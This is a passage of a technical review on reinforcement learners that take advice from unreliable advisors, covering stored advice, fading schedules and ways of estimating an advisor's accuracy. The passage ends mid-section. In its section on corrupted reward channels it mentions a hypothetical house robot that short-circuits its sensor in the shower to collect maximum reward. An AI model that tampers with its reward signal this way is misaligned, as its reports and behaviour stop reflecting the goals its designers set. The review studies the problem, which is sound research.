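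The deep-learning agent of Lin and colleagues tolerated far worse advice. It had to find an object in a maze in their copy of Minecraft, losing 1 point per step and gaining 100 for picking the object up. The simulated advisor judged each possible action as good or bad, and the program passed one of the actions judged good to the agent. When the judgements were 50% accurate, which is the same as guessing, the agent did as well as one without an advisor. Lin and colleagues conclude that any advisor more than 50% accurate gives the agent some advantage. The advantage appeared only on the harder of two maps, because the agent solved the easy one quickly without help.

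Two features of the experiment make this result less surprising. A wrong suggestion typically sent the agent into a wall, which lost it a point and a little time, whereas a wrong suggestion could end the robot's attempt. The test also took place after each training session, with the advisor switched off, so bad advice could waste training time but the agent didn't have to act on it during the test. The robot and Pac-Man experiments measured reward during learning, so every bad suggestion the learner followed directly lowered the score.

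The advisor's influence also shrank as the network's prediction error, l, fell, rather than with elapsed time. The chance of consulting the advisor is 1/(1 − ½ ln(l/l_max)), where l_max is the highest error so far. This chance starts at 100% and is still 30% when the error has fallen to a hundredth of its peak.

The agent's other safeguard, relying less on an advisor who often disagrees with it, slightly slowed learning when the advice was perfect. As accuracy fell, the safeguard seemed to cancel the benefit of having an advisor. Lin and colleagues describe its value as unclear. They note that a few training sessions that ran out of time could have lowered the averages, and each condition had only 20 sessions. A more basic problem is that the network is usually wrong early in training, so its disagreement with the advisor is weak evidence of who is mistaken.

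### Stored advice

People tire of repeating advice, so it makes sense for a learner to remember it. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on the mountain car task, which they divided into 400 states with three actions each. The simulated advisor commented on each state at most once, and the learner could reuse that advice whenever it returned to the state.

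The advisor was right 94.87% of the time and available on 47% of steps, figures taken from an earlier trial with people. A learner without memory received about 135,000 suggestions per run, while a learner with memory needed 255 and solved the task much sooner.

But at 95% accuracy, about 13 of those 255 suggestions would have been wrong, and the advisor never corrected them. When the learner always reused stored advice, it did well for a few episodes because the car's momentum carried it past the bad states. As wrong entries accumulated, the car could no longer build enough speed and got stuck, so the learner failed to solve the task.

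Gradually reducing the influence of advice solved this problem. A learner that reused advice 80% of the time at first, with this probability falling by 5% per episode, outperformed both a learner that always followed advice and one that received none. The rule, called probabilistic policy reuse, is a form of control sharing in which the advisor's share of decisions shrinks on a schedule. Bignold and colleagues argue that a learner can't simply delete the wrong entries, because it would already need to know the solution to recognise them. The schedule therefore phases out all advice, including good advice. They acknowledge that this may reduce performance somewhat if the advisor is always right.

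Even with fading, the learner with memory did worse than the one without when the advisor's accuracy was halved to 47.4%. In a state with stored advice, it would initially make a wrong move by following that advice about 42% of the time (0.8 × 0.526). The learner without memory followed wrong advice on only 12% of steps, because this advisor gave advice on less than a quarter of them. The advice still contained useful information, since 47% is well above the 33% expected from guessing among three actions. But memory made the learner repeat wrong advice without letting it weigh that advice against other advice for the same state.

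When only 48.5% of the "right" and "wrong" labels were correct, the learner with memory still beat the one without advice, which Bignold and colleagues attribute to fading. Fading can explain why these labels did little lasting harm, but not why they helped, since they were about as accurate as random guesses. The labels acted as extra reward, which may have changed how the learner explored. At 24.2%, neither learner solved the task. Advise, given that value of C, would have reversed the labels and treated the advisor as 76% accurate.

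### Advice that spreads to similar states

Storing advice for exact states is useless when states almost never recur. *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley, 2021) therefore groups similar states into clusters and stores advice for each cluster. It uses three clusters for cart pole and four for a robot that has to cross a room using camera images.

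These clusters are very coarse. Whether the cart should move left or right depends on which way the pole is falling, and a cluster containing a third of all possible states may well include both cases. Advice that is correct in one state can then be wrong in another. In a task with two actions, if the advisor is right 95% of the time and the best action in the new state is the same in 80% of cases, reused advice is right 77% of the time (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2).

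Storing advice still helped when the advisor was 94.87% accurate, and the cart-pole learner reached its final level about 100 episodes earlier. With the 47.4% accurate advisor, the learner did worse than it would have alone, whether or not it stored the advice. Cart pole has only two actions, so this advisor was slightly worse than choosing at random. The successful result also depended on a short memory, with the probability of reuse falling by 5% per step, not per episode. Nguyen and colleagues warn that keeping advice for longer with so few clusters could prevent the learner from converging.

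*Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) replaces the clusters with a neural network that summarises the last 16 states. The learner reuses advice from past situations with similar summaries, as long as the stored suggestions roughly agree. On cart pole, it reused advice about 28,000 times, compared with 6,000 for the clusters and 18 for a memory of exact states. It learned faster early on in all four tasks, including control of a four-legged robot.

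The method's weaknesses appeared later in training, even with an advisor who was always right. When Liang and Cruz loosened the standard for "similar" on the four-legged robot, the learner improved faster at first but then failed to converge, because it kept using advice that no longer fitted. When they lowered the advisor's accuracy to 90%, the method was as sensitive to the errors as older methods were. Better matching finds relevant old advice more often, but it does not check whether that advice was correct.

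A rule covers many states at once. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) gave a learner one rule for the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. The rule was to go up when on a ladder, and they built it in by raising the Q-value of "up" on every ladder. The learner began to climb down ladders so that it could climb them again, because the raised value made being on a ladder look better than finishing the climb.

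The rule was correct in every state it covered, so its accuracy in the sense of C was 1. The harm came from treating advice as value, as with the praise that sent virtual dogs round in circles. The measured damage was smaller than the story suggests. Golivand and colleagues checked each final policy against three rules for good play. The learner satisfied all three with the ladder rule alone, and dropped to two only when they combined the rule with reward shaping. In a harder version with a hostile monkey, learners satisfied one of four rules with or without advance advice. Learners that could ask up to three questions when they were uncertain satisfied three rules, or all four if the advisor also named the relevant state features.

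### What sets the slope

No experiment here varied the method, the fading and the harm caused by errors together, so their separate effects must be partly inferred. The harm caused by errors probably explains most of the gap between the robot, which gained nothing from advice that was 75% correct, and the Minecraft agent, for which advice stopped helping only when it was no more accurate than guessing. That harm depends mostly on the task, and a designer can do little about it except measure it before deciding how much advice to accept.

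Fading out the advisor's influence limits how long a mistake lasts. It protects the final policy more than the early episodes, when that influence is highest, and it also discards good advice. It works best where the environment reward can take over from the advisor. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) deals with a learner that has no such reward, only noisy "right" and "wrong" labels, and it assumes that the proportion of wrong labels is known.

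Modelling accuracy is the only one of the three that reduces the weight of bad advice without also reducing the weight of good advice. At C = 0.55, it made an otherwise ruinous advisor harmless. The evidence for it is still narrow, because it comes mainly from two small games in which errors were independent and the learner knew the true value of C.

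## What happens when the learner assumes the wrong accuracy?

A learner using Advise needs a value for the advisor's accuracy before it can weigh labels, and the designer's guess will rarely be exactly right. If the assumed accuracy is Ĉ, each label moves the log-odds that an action is optimal by log(Ĉ/(1 − Ĉ)), regardless of the true accuracy C.

If the advisor is right 60% of the time but the learner assumes 90%, the learner gives each label a weight of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, which is about 5.4 times the correct weight of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. After two "wrong" labels and no "right" labels on an action, the learner puts the odds against that action at 81 to 1, when they should be 2.25 to 1.

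For any Ĉ above 0.5, the labels favour the action with the highest net count. The exact value affects how easily rewards can outweigh the labels and how often the learner still tries the other actions.

### Too low, too high or backwards

Underestimating C wastes advice. If the learner assumes Ĉ = 0.55 when C = 0.8, it gives each label about a seventh of the correct weight. It then needs about 38 labels on average, instead of 7, to become 99% certain that an action is optimal. Until then, it relies on rewards, much as it would without an advisor.

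Overestimating C makes the learner certain too early. With C = 0.6 and Ĉ = 0.9, it becomes 99% certain once the net count reaches 3 in either direction, which takes about 8 labels. In 23% of cases, the count for an optimal action reaches −3 before +3, and the learner wrongly concludes that the action is not optimal. With Ĉ = 0.6, the learner would need a net count of 12, which takes about 59 labels, and would reach the wrong conclusion first in less than 1% of cases.

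One common score for a belief is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. By this score, one label from an advisor with C = 0.6 leaves the learner worse off on average than no label if Ĉ is above about 0.7. For C = 0.8, the limit is about 0.96. Underestimating C is never worse on average than ignoring the label, as long as Ĉ stays above 0.5.

The worst error is to assume the advisor's accuracy is above 0.5 when it is below, or the reverse, because the learner then reads every label backwards and more labels make it more wrong. The table shows the odds for a learner that assumes Ĉ = 0.8 and receives ten labels on an optimal action, using the average net count for each true accuracy.

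| True accuracy C | Average net count | Odds the learner calculates | Correct odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +8 | 65,536 to 1 for | 43 million to 1 for |
| 0.8 | +6 | 4,096 to 1 for | 4,096 to 1 for |
| 0.6 | +2 | 16 to 1 for | 2.25 to 1 for |
| 0.5 | 0 | even | even |
| 0.4 | −2 | 16 to 1 against | 2.25 to 1 for |
| 0.2 | −6 | 4,096 to 1 against | 4,096 to 1 for |

The row for C = 0.5 shows an average, so it understates how overconfident the learner can become. After 25 random labels, the net count is typically about five away from zero. The learner would then put the odds at about 1,000 to 1 for or against the action, even though the labels carry no information.

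### The long run

If C is above 0.5 and errors are independent, the net count of an optimal action eventually becomes positive and keeps growing. A learner with Ĉ = 0.51 and one with Ĉ = 0.99 therefore both end up certain that the action is optimal.

A wrong Ĉ above 0.5 therefore does its harm early in learning. With C = 0.6, about 15% of optimal actions have a negative net count after 25 labels, and about 2% do after 101. These percentages don't depend on Ĉ, but a learner with a high Ĉ acts on the misleading counts with much more confidence. In a task where one wrong move ends the attempt, this can lead to many early failures.

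The long run may also never arrive in tasks where the same state rarely recurs.

*Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) analyses the extreme case of a learner that assumes an expert always picks the best option. The learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, and sees the results of the expert's choices but not the choices themselves. As data accumulate, the learner settles on whichever description of the world best explains those results.

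If the expert occasionally picks another option at random, the true description still fits best and the learner only learns more slowly. If the expert is trying to mislead, a false description fits better beyond some threshold, and the learner becomes "confidently wrong", with losses that grow in proportion to time. The threshold depends on the problem. It is C = 0.5 for right/wrong labels with independent errors that are equally likely on every action.

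### When the advisor repeats a mistake

The long-run argument fails when an advisor has a fixed opinion of each move and repeats it. Where that opinion is wrong, the learner becomes certain of the wrong answer for any Ĉ above 0.5, and a value closer to 0.5 only delays this.

When an advisor repeats one opinion ten times, the ten labels contain as much evidence as a single label, so each should get a tenth of the usual weight. If 80% of the opinions are right, each label's weight should be log(0.8/0.2)/10, or 0.14, which corresponds to Ĉ = 0.53. A designer could measure this advisor's accuracy perfectly, set Ĉ to 0.8, and still give the labels ten times too much weight. The best value of Ĉ depends on both how common the errors are and how independent they are.

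*Human irrationality* (2021) found a similar problem in reward inference, where a program infers what a person wants from their behaviour. When the simulated person was systematically irrational and the program treated the errors as random noise, its conclusions could be worse than its initial beliefs. Identifying the type of irrationality, even without modelling it exactly, significantly improved the results.

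### When overestimating helped

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with wrong values of Ĉ in their small Pac-Man and Frogger games. The simulated advisor had C = 0.8 and L = 0.5, and the learner assumed 0.55, 0.8 or 1.0.

With Ĉ = 0.55, the learner did about as well as one without an advisor. With Ĉ = 1.0, it learned faster than with the correct value in both games. This is surprising because 1.0 is the worst possible assumption under the logarithmic score. A single mistaken label gives the truth a probability of zero.

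The likely explanation is that Advise chooses actions at random, in proportion to its estimate of the probability that each is best. After one "right" label from an advisor with C = 0.8, the labelled move has a 57% chance of being the best of four. A learner that always took that move would be right 57% of the time. Advise takes it only 57% of the time and divides the rest among the other moves, so it picks the best move 39% of the time. A higher Ĉ makes its choices less random. Action biasing, which also gave the advice more weight than its accuracy justified, beat Advise in Pac-Man with the same advisor.

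Frequent labels also limited the damage from overconfidence. As Ĉ approaches 1, the learner takes the action with the highest net count. If that action is bad, the advisor calls it "wrong" four times out of five, so its count falls below that of another action. With half of all moves labelled, this usually takes only a few visits to the state.

Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is very rare. Suppose the only label in a state is a mistaken "wrong" on the best of four moves, and the learner has no preference from rewards yet. With Ĉ = 0.8, it tries the best move on about one visit in 13. With Ĉ = 0.99, that falls to about one visit in 300, so the learner has little chance to discover the mistake from rewards. If L = 0.01, the next label of any kind arrives after 100 visits on average. With Ĉ = 1, rewards can't correct the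 mistake, and the learner avoids the best move until further labels change the counts.

The experiment did not test this warning, because L was 0.5 throughout. One of the paper's reviewers had asked Griffith and colleagues to try feedback rates below 1%, but the lowest rate in the published paper is 10%, with perfectly accurate labels. The same reviewer suggested that designers "err upward", and the published paper recommends the closest overestimate of C. In a shorter version, Griffith and colleagues describe the gain from overestimating as slight and recommend a value as close to C as possible. This advice is safer because the evidence for erring upward comes from one advisor setting in two small games.

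### When a fixed assumption failed

Yamagata and colleagues did the reverse experiment, keeping Ĉ at 0.8 while varying the true accuracy. They also used a small Pac-Man board and one simulated advisor at a time, with L = 0.2, and averaged 200 runs of 2,000 games. They report that a wrong Ĉ severely affected overall performance.

This doesn't contradict the earlier result. In Griffith and colleagues' test, the advisor's accuracy was fixed at 80% and every assumed value was above 0.5, so the learner never took a label to mean its opposite. Overestimating the advisor made the learner follow mostly correct advice more closely. Yamagata and colleagues included advisors who were usually wrong, such as one with C = 0.2, and the learner treated their labels as good advice. It also gave nearly random labels, from advisors with C close to 0.5, the same weight as good ones.

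The environment reward could not easily repair the damage, because the advisor kept giving labels throughout learning. Under Yamagata and colleagues' exploration rule, with Ĉ = 0.8, each unit of net count offsets a Q-value gap of about 2 points. If the learner makes the same bad move 1,000 times from one position, an advisor with C = 0.2 gives it about 200 labels and a net count of around +120. This offsets a gap of about 250 points, or half the reward for winning a game. Cederborg and colleagues' learner was less vulnerable because it received all its labels before it began to play. The net counts stayed fixed while the Q-values improved, and the learner always found an optimal policy eventually.

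The harm came from the wrong assumption about accuracy, not from a lack of information in the labels. When Yamagata and colleagues let the learner estimate the advisor's accuracy as it learned, advisors with C = 0.2 and C = 0.8 were about equally useful.

### Whether to guess high or low

Research on reward inference supports guessing a low accuracy. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied a common model in which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and mistakes become less frequent as β grows. When the person chooses between two options whose rewards differ by d, the log-odds of choosing the better one are βd. Assuming too high a β therefore has the same effect as assuming too high a Ĉ.

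In simulated grid worlds, Ghosal and colleagues had a program infer a person's goal from five pieces of feedback. Assuming β = 1 gave much worse results than a fitted value when the person was far noisier than assumed, but did little harm when the person was more reliable. They also prove that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the person's true goal falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, and they recommend erring on the low side when no good estimate is available. Similarly, in Advise, one mistaken label divides the odds of the truth by 4 when Ĉ = 0.8 and by 99 when Ĉ = 0.99.

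The difference from Griffith and colleagues' advice probably comes from the setting. With five pieces of feedback and no environment reward, the program had little chance to recover from an early mistake. It also planned using the average of its beliefs about the goal instead of acting on them at random, so overconfidence could not help by making its behaviour less random. Overestimating accuracy makes sense only when feedback is frequent and the advisor is known to be good. Underestimating it limits the damage from a mediocre advisor, but a learner that assumes any value above 0.5 will still misread an advisor who is usually wrong.

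An estimate of a person's accuracy need not be perfect to help. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that, under certain assumptions, each improvement in the model of the person makes the inferred reward more accurate. In a small study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β helped when people demonstrated a task through deliberately awkward controls. It made little difference when people compared two options, because they already answered almost perfectly. To fit β, the researchers told people what goal to pursue and measured how well their feedback matched it. They acknowledge that this calibration may be difficult in some settings.

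## How can a learner estimate an advisor's accuracy as it goes?

Ghosal and colleagues could measure how reliable people were because they had told those people which goal to pursue. A learner in the middle of a task can't check its advisor this way. It can count how often the advisor says "right", but it needs other evidence about which actions are best to count how often the advisor is correct, and a learner with plenty of that evidence would have little use for an advisor.

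### What the learner can check advice against

The most obvious check is the environment reward. If the advisor keeps calling a move "wrong" but the learner keeps winning games that include it, the advisor is probably mistaken. Reward can expose a fixed misconception, whereas more labels from the same person would just repeat it. But reward often comes late and reflects many moves at once. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, scores each label by the highest total reward of any attempt in which it occurred. A high total supports a "right" label and counts against a "wrong" one. Because the method uses the highest total, one lost game doesn't discredit a good label. But if the learner wins despite a bad move, a mistaken "right" label for that move can look correct.

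A learner can measure an advisor's self-consistency without any reward, but this can't distinguish an advisor with C = 0.8 from one with C = 0.2. An advisor with fixed opinions is also always self-consistent. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, but frequent contradictions suggest that many of the labels are wrong.

People often contradict themselves. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) compares feedback from 50 evaluators on three games with the behaviour they were watching, and shows that nearly identical behaviour sometimes received very different scores. Some of these contradictions may not be errors, however. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that whether trainers praise or criticise a decision depends on how the learner currently behaves. A trainer might praise a beginner's clumsy attempt but criticise the same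 attempt once the learner has improved.

A learner can identify one bad advisor in a good group by checking whether the advisors agree, again without any reward. This method misses mistakes that the whole group shares, and it requires more than one advisor.

### Why the learner has to trust something

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved that a learner whose reward signal may be false can't correct it without some assumption about how it is false. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. If the robot allows for every possible kind of corruption, it can't tell whether the shower reward is false or the reward for baking cakes is.

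The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mirror world replaces each true reward r with 1 − r and changes the sensor's errors so that its readings stay the same. The learner sees the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step. Therefore, in the worst case, every learner falls short of the best possible score by at least half as much as the worst learner does.

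The same argument applies to labels. Suppose a state has two actions, left and right. An advisor with C = 0.8 gives the same pattern of labels when left is best as an advisor with C = 0.2 gives when right is best, so a learner can't tell the two cases apart from labels alone, however many it collects.

Assuming that corruption is rare doesn't necessarily help a learner find the true rewards. Suppose it reads a reward of 0 in one state and 1 in another, and knows that at most one of the states gives false readings. The true rewards could still be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If it can also observe each state's reward from the other state and gets the same readings, only 0 and 1 remains possible, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues show that the learner can find the true rewards if it can observe each one from a state it knows to be safe.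 Otherwise it needs to observe each one from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number that could be corrupt, so that the correct readings are always in the majority.

In interactive reinforcement learning, the designer usually meets this requirement by declaring the environment reward trustworthy. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues cite the theorem as their reason for doing so. The estimate of the advisor's accuracy is then only as good as the reward function. Yamagata and colleagues suggest checking the reward function as well as the advisor when the advisor's estimated accuracy is low.

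### Estimating C from the learner's own values

Yamagata and colleagues use the learner's Q-values to check the advisor's accuracy. Their method adapts expectation-maximisation, a standard way to estimate a quantity that depends on something unobserved, in this case whether action a is optimal in state s. If the learner knew this, C would be the share of labels that agree with it. Since the learner doesn't know, it alternates between two steps.

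- The E-step calculates P₁, the probability that the action is optimal. It multiplies the learner's own policy by the weights that Advise would give the labels under the current estimate of C, then rescales.
- The M-step treats P₁ as the answer key and calculates the expected share of correct labels. With u "right" labels and v "wrong" ones, the new estimate is C = [P₁u + (1 − P₁)v] / (u + v).

The calculation starts at C = 0.5, where labels have no weight, so the first E-step returns the learner's own policy unchanged.

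Suppose a state has two actions, A and B. The learner's policy gives A a probability of 0.9, and the advisor has called A "right" four times and "wrong" once. The first E-step gives P₁ = 0.9, and the M-step gives C = (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1)/5 = 0.74. The second E-step also uses the labels as evidence. A has three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, so the odds in favour of A are 9 × (0.74/0.26)³, or about 208 to 1. P₁ rises to 0.995 and C to 0.80, where it stays.

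The same five labels give very different results if the learner starts with a different opinion of A.

| Learner's own probability for A | C after one round | C after two rounds | Final C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The labels determine how far the estimate ends up from 0.5, and the learner's own policy determines whether it ends up above or below. Even a slight preference is enough to set the direction. If the learner gives A a probability of 0.51, the estimate climbs to about 0.79, because each round makes the labels look more reliable and A look more likely to be optimal.

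With four actions and no preference among them, the learner gives A a one-in-four chance of being optimal. It therefore treats the praise for A as probably mistaken, and its estimate of the advisor's accuracy falls to 0.35 after one round and eventually to 0.2.

### Averaging over states

One state gives a poor estimate. With a single label, the method ends at C = 1 or C = 0 unless the learner is exactly undecided. Yamagata and colleagues therefore keep a running average over the state-action pairs that the learner actually visits:

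C ← C + α [ C(s, a) − C ]

Here C(s, a) is the estimate from the current pair. If it has weight w and the earlier estimates have total weight W, the learning rate is α = w/(w + W). This α minimises the expected squared error of the average if the errors in the old and new estimates are independent. They are only partly independent, because a learner that returns to the same position mostly reuses the same labels.

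The weight w is the number of labels in the state multiplied by the sum of the absolute Q-values there. This sum roughly measures how much the learner knows about the state. Q-values start at zero, so if they are still near zero, the learner has learned little. Yamagata and colleagues acknowledge that this measure works only if Q-values start near zero, and that it could be improved.

After each update, W becomes w + 0.98W. Without the decay factor of 0.98, α would keep shrinking and the average would almost stop moving. With the factor and equal weights, α settles at about 2%, and the influence of an old estimate halves roughly every 34 visits. The earliest estimates, made when the learner's own policy was worst, therefore fade, and the average can track changes in the advisor's accuracy.

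This was enough to make advisors with C = 0.2 and C = 0.8 about equally useful in the single-advisor Pac-Man test. The further C was from 0.5, in either direction, the faster the learner improved. Yamagata and colleagues report only the rewards for this test, but they plot the estimates for a run with eight advisors, and all of them converged to the true values. The method estimates each advisor separately, so it could plausibly do about as well with one advisor. But with eight, advice from the others could also have improved the Q-values used to check each advisor.

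### Judging the advisor by values the advice helped to form

The learner judges the advisor using its own Q-values, which depend on the moves it has tried, and the advice influences those moves. Suppose left is the best move in some position, but the advisor mistakenly calls it "wrong". The learner goes right and gradually raises Q(s, right) to 5 points, while Q(s, left) stays at zero for lack of experience. Under Yamagata and colleagues' exploration rule, a gap of 5 points gives right a 97% chance of being chosen. The learner treats this as the probability that right is optimal, so it counts the mistaken label as almost certainly correct and trusts the advisor more.

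Part of the problem is that the exploration rule measures how strongly the learner prefers a move but ignores how much evidence supports that preference. A 5-point gap produces the same 97% whether it comes from three visits or three thousand. The Bayesian Q-values that Griffith and colleagues used would give a less confident estimate for a move the learner had barely tried.

The loop can also help the learner. A good advisor leads it to rewarding positions sooner, which improves the Q-values and so the estimate of C. Even if the advisor is bad, a learner that occasionally tries the neglected move will eventually receive rewards that raise the move's value, and the advisor's score will fall. The Pac-Man results suggest that this happens soon enough in a small game with frequent rewards. When reward comes only at the end of a long task, the Q-values may still be uninformative when advice would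 be most useful.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues point out that a learner has no ground truth to check the feedback against until it has learned the value function, and by then it no longer needs to correct the feedback.

### Checking the advisor outside the loop

An agent can avoid the circularity by solving the task before listening to the advisor. Asmar and Kochenderfer do this for tasks in which the agent knows the rules but can't see the whole state, such as chasing a hidden opponent. The agent first calculates the value of every action in every possible state. Advice is still useful afterwards because the advisor may know which state the agent is in.

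They model the advisor with the exp(β × value) rule that Ghosal and colleagues used. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3 points, an advisor with β = 1 suggests them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The agent considers five values of β (0, 1, 2, 5 and 10) and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule. If it starts with 20% on each and knows the state, a single suggestion of the worst action raises the probability of β = 0, a random advisor, to 76%.

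In one version of a rock-collecting task, the agent scored 21.6 without advice. With a poor advisor (β = 1), agents that did not model reliability scored between 12.4 and 17.6, and an agent that assumed β = 5 scored 15.0. The agent that inferred β scored 23.6, the same as an agent given the true value from the start. This is strong evidence that the inference works when the action values are correct, but few learners in this field have correct values before they begin.

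A designer can also test the advisor on questions with known answers. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their advisor was a vision-language model that looked at the final screenshot and judged whether the agent had completed the task. They set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks, labelled the outcomes, and measured how often the evaluator missed a success (e₊) and how often it accepted a failure (e₋). They then replaced each verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a corrected reward:

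corrected reward = (verdict − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

With e₊ = 0.2 and e₋ = 0.1, for example, the learner receives a reward of 1.29 for a verdict of success and −0.14 for a verdict of failure. The average reward is then 1 for a real success and 0 for a real failure. Unlike a single C, the two rates can describe a lenient evaluator, which is more likely to pass a failure than to reject a success.

Compared with using uncorrected verdicts, the correction raised success rates on all three benchmarks, from 14.9% to 20.3% on macOS, 35.7% to 44.2% on Windows, and 41.8% to 43.2% on Linux. Each operating system had a separate agent. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that the error rates may drift during training, because a better agent reaches screens unlike those in the calibration set. A running estimate could detect drift that a test before training would miss.

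A running estimate of an advisor's accuracy can be wrong even when it is based on verified answers. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) tracks the reliability of six language models acting as advisors, updating a memory after each verified result. As the proportion of misleading information rose, the advisors' accuracy and estimated reliability both fell, but the estimates did not match the actual accuracy. Such estimates may be good enough to rank advisors but not accurate enough to use as C.

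### A richer model of how people give feedback

A single C treats every suboptimal action as equally wrong. People often don't. Someone who wants a lamp at 55% brightness may well say "right" at 44% and would probably say "wrong" at 99%. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, model this by letting the probability of praise fall with d, the distance between the action and the one the trainer prefers:

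P("right") = μ₊ × exp(−d²/2σ²)

P("wrong") = μ₋ × [1 − (1 − ε) × exp(−d²/2σ²)]

The trainer says nothing the rest of the time. The parameters μ₊ and μ₋ are the highest probabilities of praise and criticism, and σ describes how tolerant the trainer is. The small constant ε leaves some chance of criticism even for the preferred action. With μ₊ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the trainer praises the preferred action 90% of the time, an action one step away 55% of the time, and an action two steps away 12% of the time. With σ = 3, the last two figures rise to 85% and 72%, so one "right" label is much weaker evidence of which action the trainer prefers.

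The algorithm alternates between two estimates. It first holds σ fixed and finds the preferred action in each state that best explains the whole history, including silences, while averaging over possible values of μ₊ and μ₋. It then holds those actions fixed and adjusts σ by gradient descent, comparing how often the trainer praised each action with how often the trainer praised the estimated preferred action. If those rates are 0.5 and 0.9, σ should make the ratio of the two probabilities about 0.56. Using ratios removes μ₊ from the calculation.

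This method uses the trainer's own preference as the standard instead of an environment reward, so it can estimate how closely the labels follow that preference but can't detect a bad preference. That suits lighting, where the goal is to satisfy the user's preference. The method also requires actions that lie on a scale, such as brightness levels, so it can't be applied to the moves in Pac-Man.

He and colleagues tested the method with 40 people who trained a virtual dog to catch rats and 40 students who taught a lamp with ten brightness levels which one they preferred for reading, watching videos and talking. In the lamp task, the method needed an average of 6.0 steps per situation, compared with 8.2 for an earlier algorithm by Robert Loftin and colleagues, which assumes that people praise only the best action. Students who set the level themselves took 7.9 steps, partly because they tended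 to jump from a level that was too bright to a very dark one. In the dog task, the method also did significantly better than the earlier algorithm on every measure.

In simulations with a true σ of 1, learners with σ fixed at 0.1 or 3 did worse than one that started at 3 and adjusted it, and a learner with the correct value did best. The adjustment worked least well with nine actions and 15 steps per state. He and colleagues explain that the learner had not yet found the preferred actions, so it treated the wrong action as the favourite when comparing praise rates and moved σ in the wrong direction. This is the same circularity as in Yamagata and colleagues' method, although here the uncertain standard is the trainer's preference.

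### Scoring each label instead of the advisor

An estimate of C gives every label from the same advisor the same weight. If 30% of the labels are wrong, the correct 70% lose much of their influence. It would be better to identify the wrong labels.

*CANDERE-COACH* attempts this for a learner with no environment reward. It trains a small neural network, the classifier, to predict whether the teacher would call an action right or wrong in a given state. The classifier first learns from a small set of correct labels. The algorithm then repeatedly draws a batch of stored labels and ranks them by how well they fit the classifier's predictions. If the noise rate is 30%, it keeps the 70% that fit best. It also keeps some of the worst-fitting labels but reverses them, since the opposite of a wrong yes/no label must be right. The learner and the classifier then train on the cleaned batch.

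The filter works because neural networks tend to learn consistent patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a random error stands out against correct labels on similar states. But an advisor's misconception would produce similar errors, which the classifier could learn as part of the pattern. The tests did not cover this case because a program flipped the labels at random.

Without the filter, the underlying algorithm, Deep COACH, eventually learned to balance the cart pole even with 40% of labels wrong, provided the supply of labels was unlimited. With a limit of 1,000 labels, its performance deteriorated badly and it even lost skills it had already learned. The filter made the most difference under such limits:

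| Task | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | Little advantage over Deep COACH | Learned well | Learned well, but unstable |
| Door Key (find a key, open a door) | Little advantage over Deep COACH | Beat Deep COACH | Beat Deep COACH |
| Lunar Lander (land a spacecraft) | Reached the success score | Reached the success score | Best score, but below success |

The classifier has to keep learning along with the agent. On cart pole with 30% noise, the classifier started with 25 correct examples, and continued training raised the share of correct labels in the filtered data to about 95%. Without further training, that share fell as the agent reached unfamiliar states.

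These results depend on information that a designer may not have. The algorithm assumes a known, constant noise rate, so someone must already have estimated the advisor's accuracy. It also requires the initial correct examples, about 20 to 30 for cart pole and 150 for Lunar Lander. An expert program supplied these by identifying the best action in each sampled state and marking all others wrong. When the initial examples also contained errors, the method still worked with 10% or 20% noise, but performance declined at 30%.

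*CANDERE-COACH* also assumes that each action in each state has one correct label that never changes. Deep COACH descends from an algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues designed for trainers whose labels change as the learner improves. If such a trainer raises their standards, the filter may treat the new labels as errors and reverse them.

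## How quickly does a learner discount an unreliable advisor?

*Should I Trust You?* (Love, Ajoodha and Rosman, 2021) introduced CLUE (Cautiously Learning with Unreliable Experts), an algorithm that counts how many of an advisor's suggestions look correct. A journal version, *Who should I trust?*, appeared in 2023.

CLUE deals with decisions that don't affect each other. For example, a care robot might choose a task, such as dispensing medicine or calling for help, based on what its sensors show. In each trial, the robot observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward. The advisor may then name the best action for that state, and the robot stores this advice for the next time the state occurs.

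### Keeping score

CLUE counts a suggestion as correct if the suggested action has the highest value in the learner's own estimates. If x of the advisor's n suggestions have passed this check, the estimated accuracy is:

estimate = (x + α₀) / (n + α₀ + β₀)

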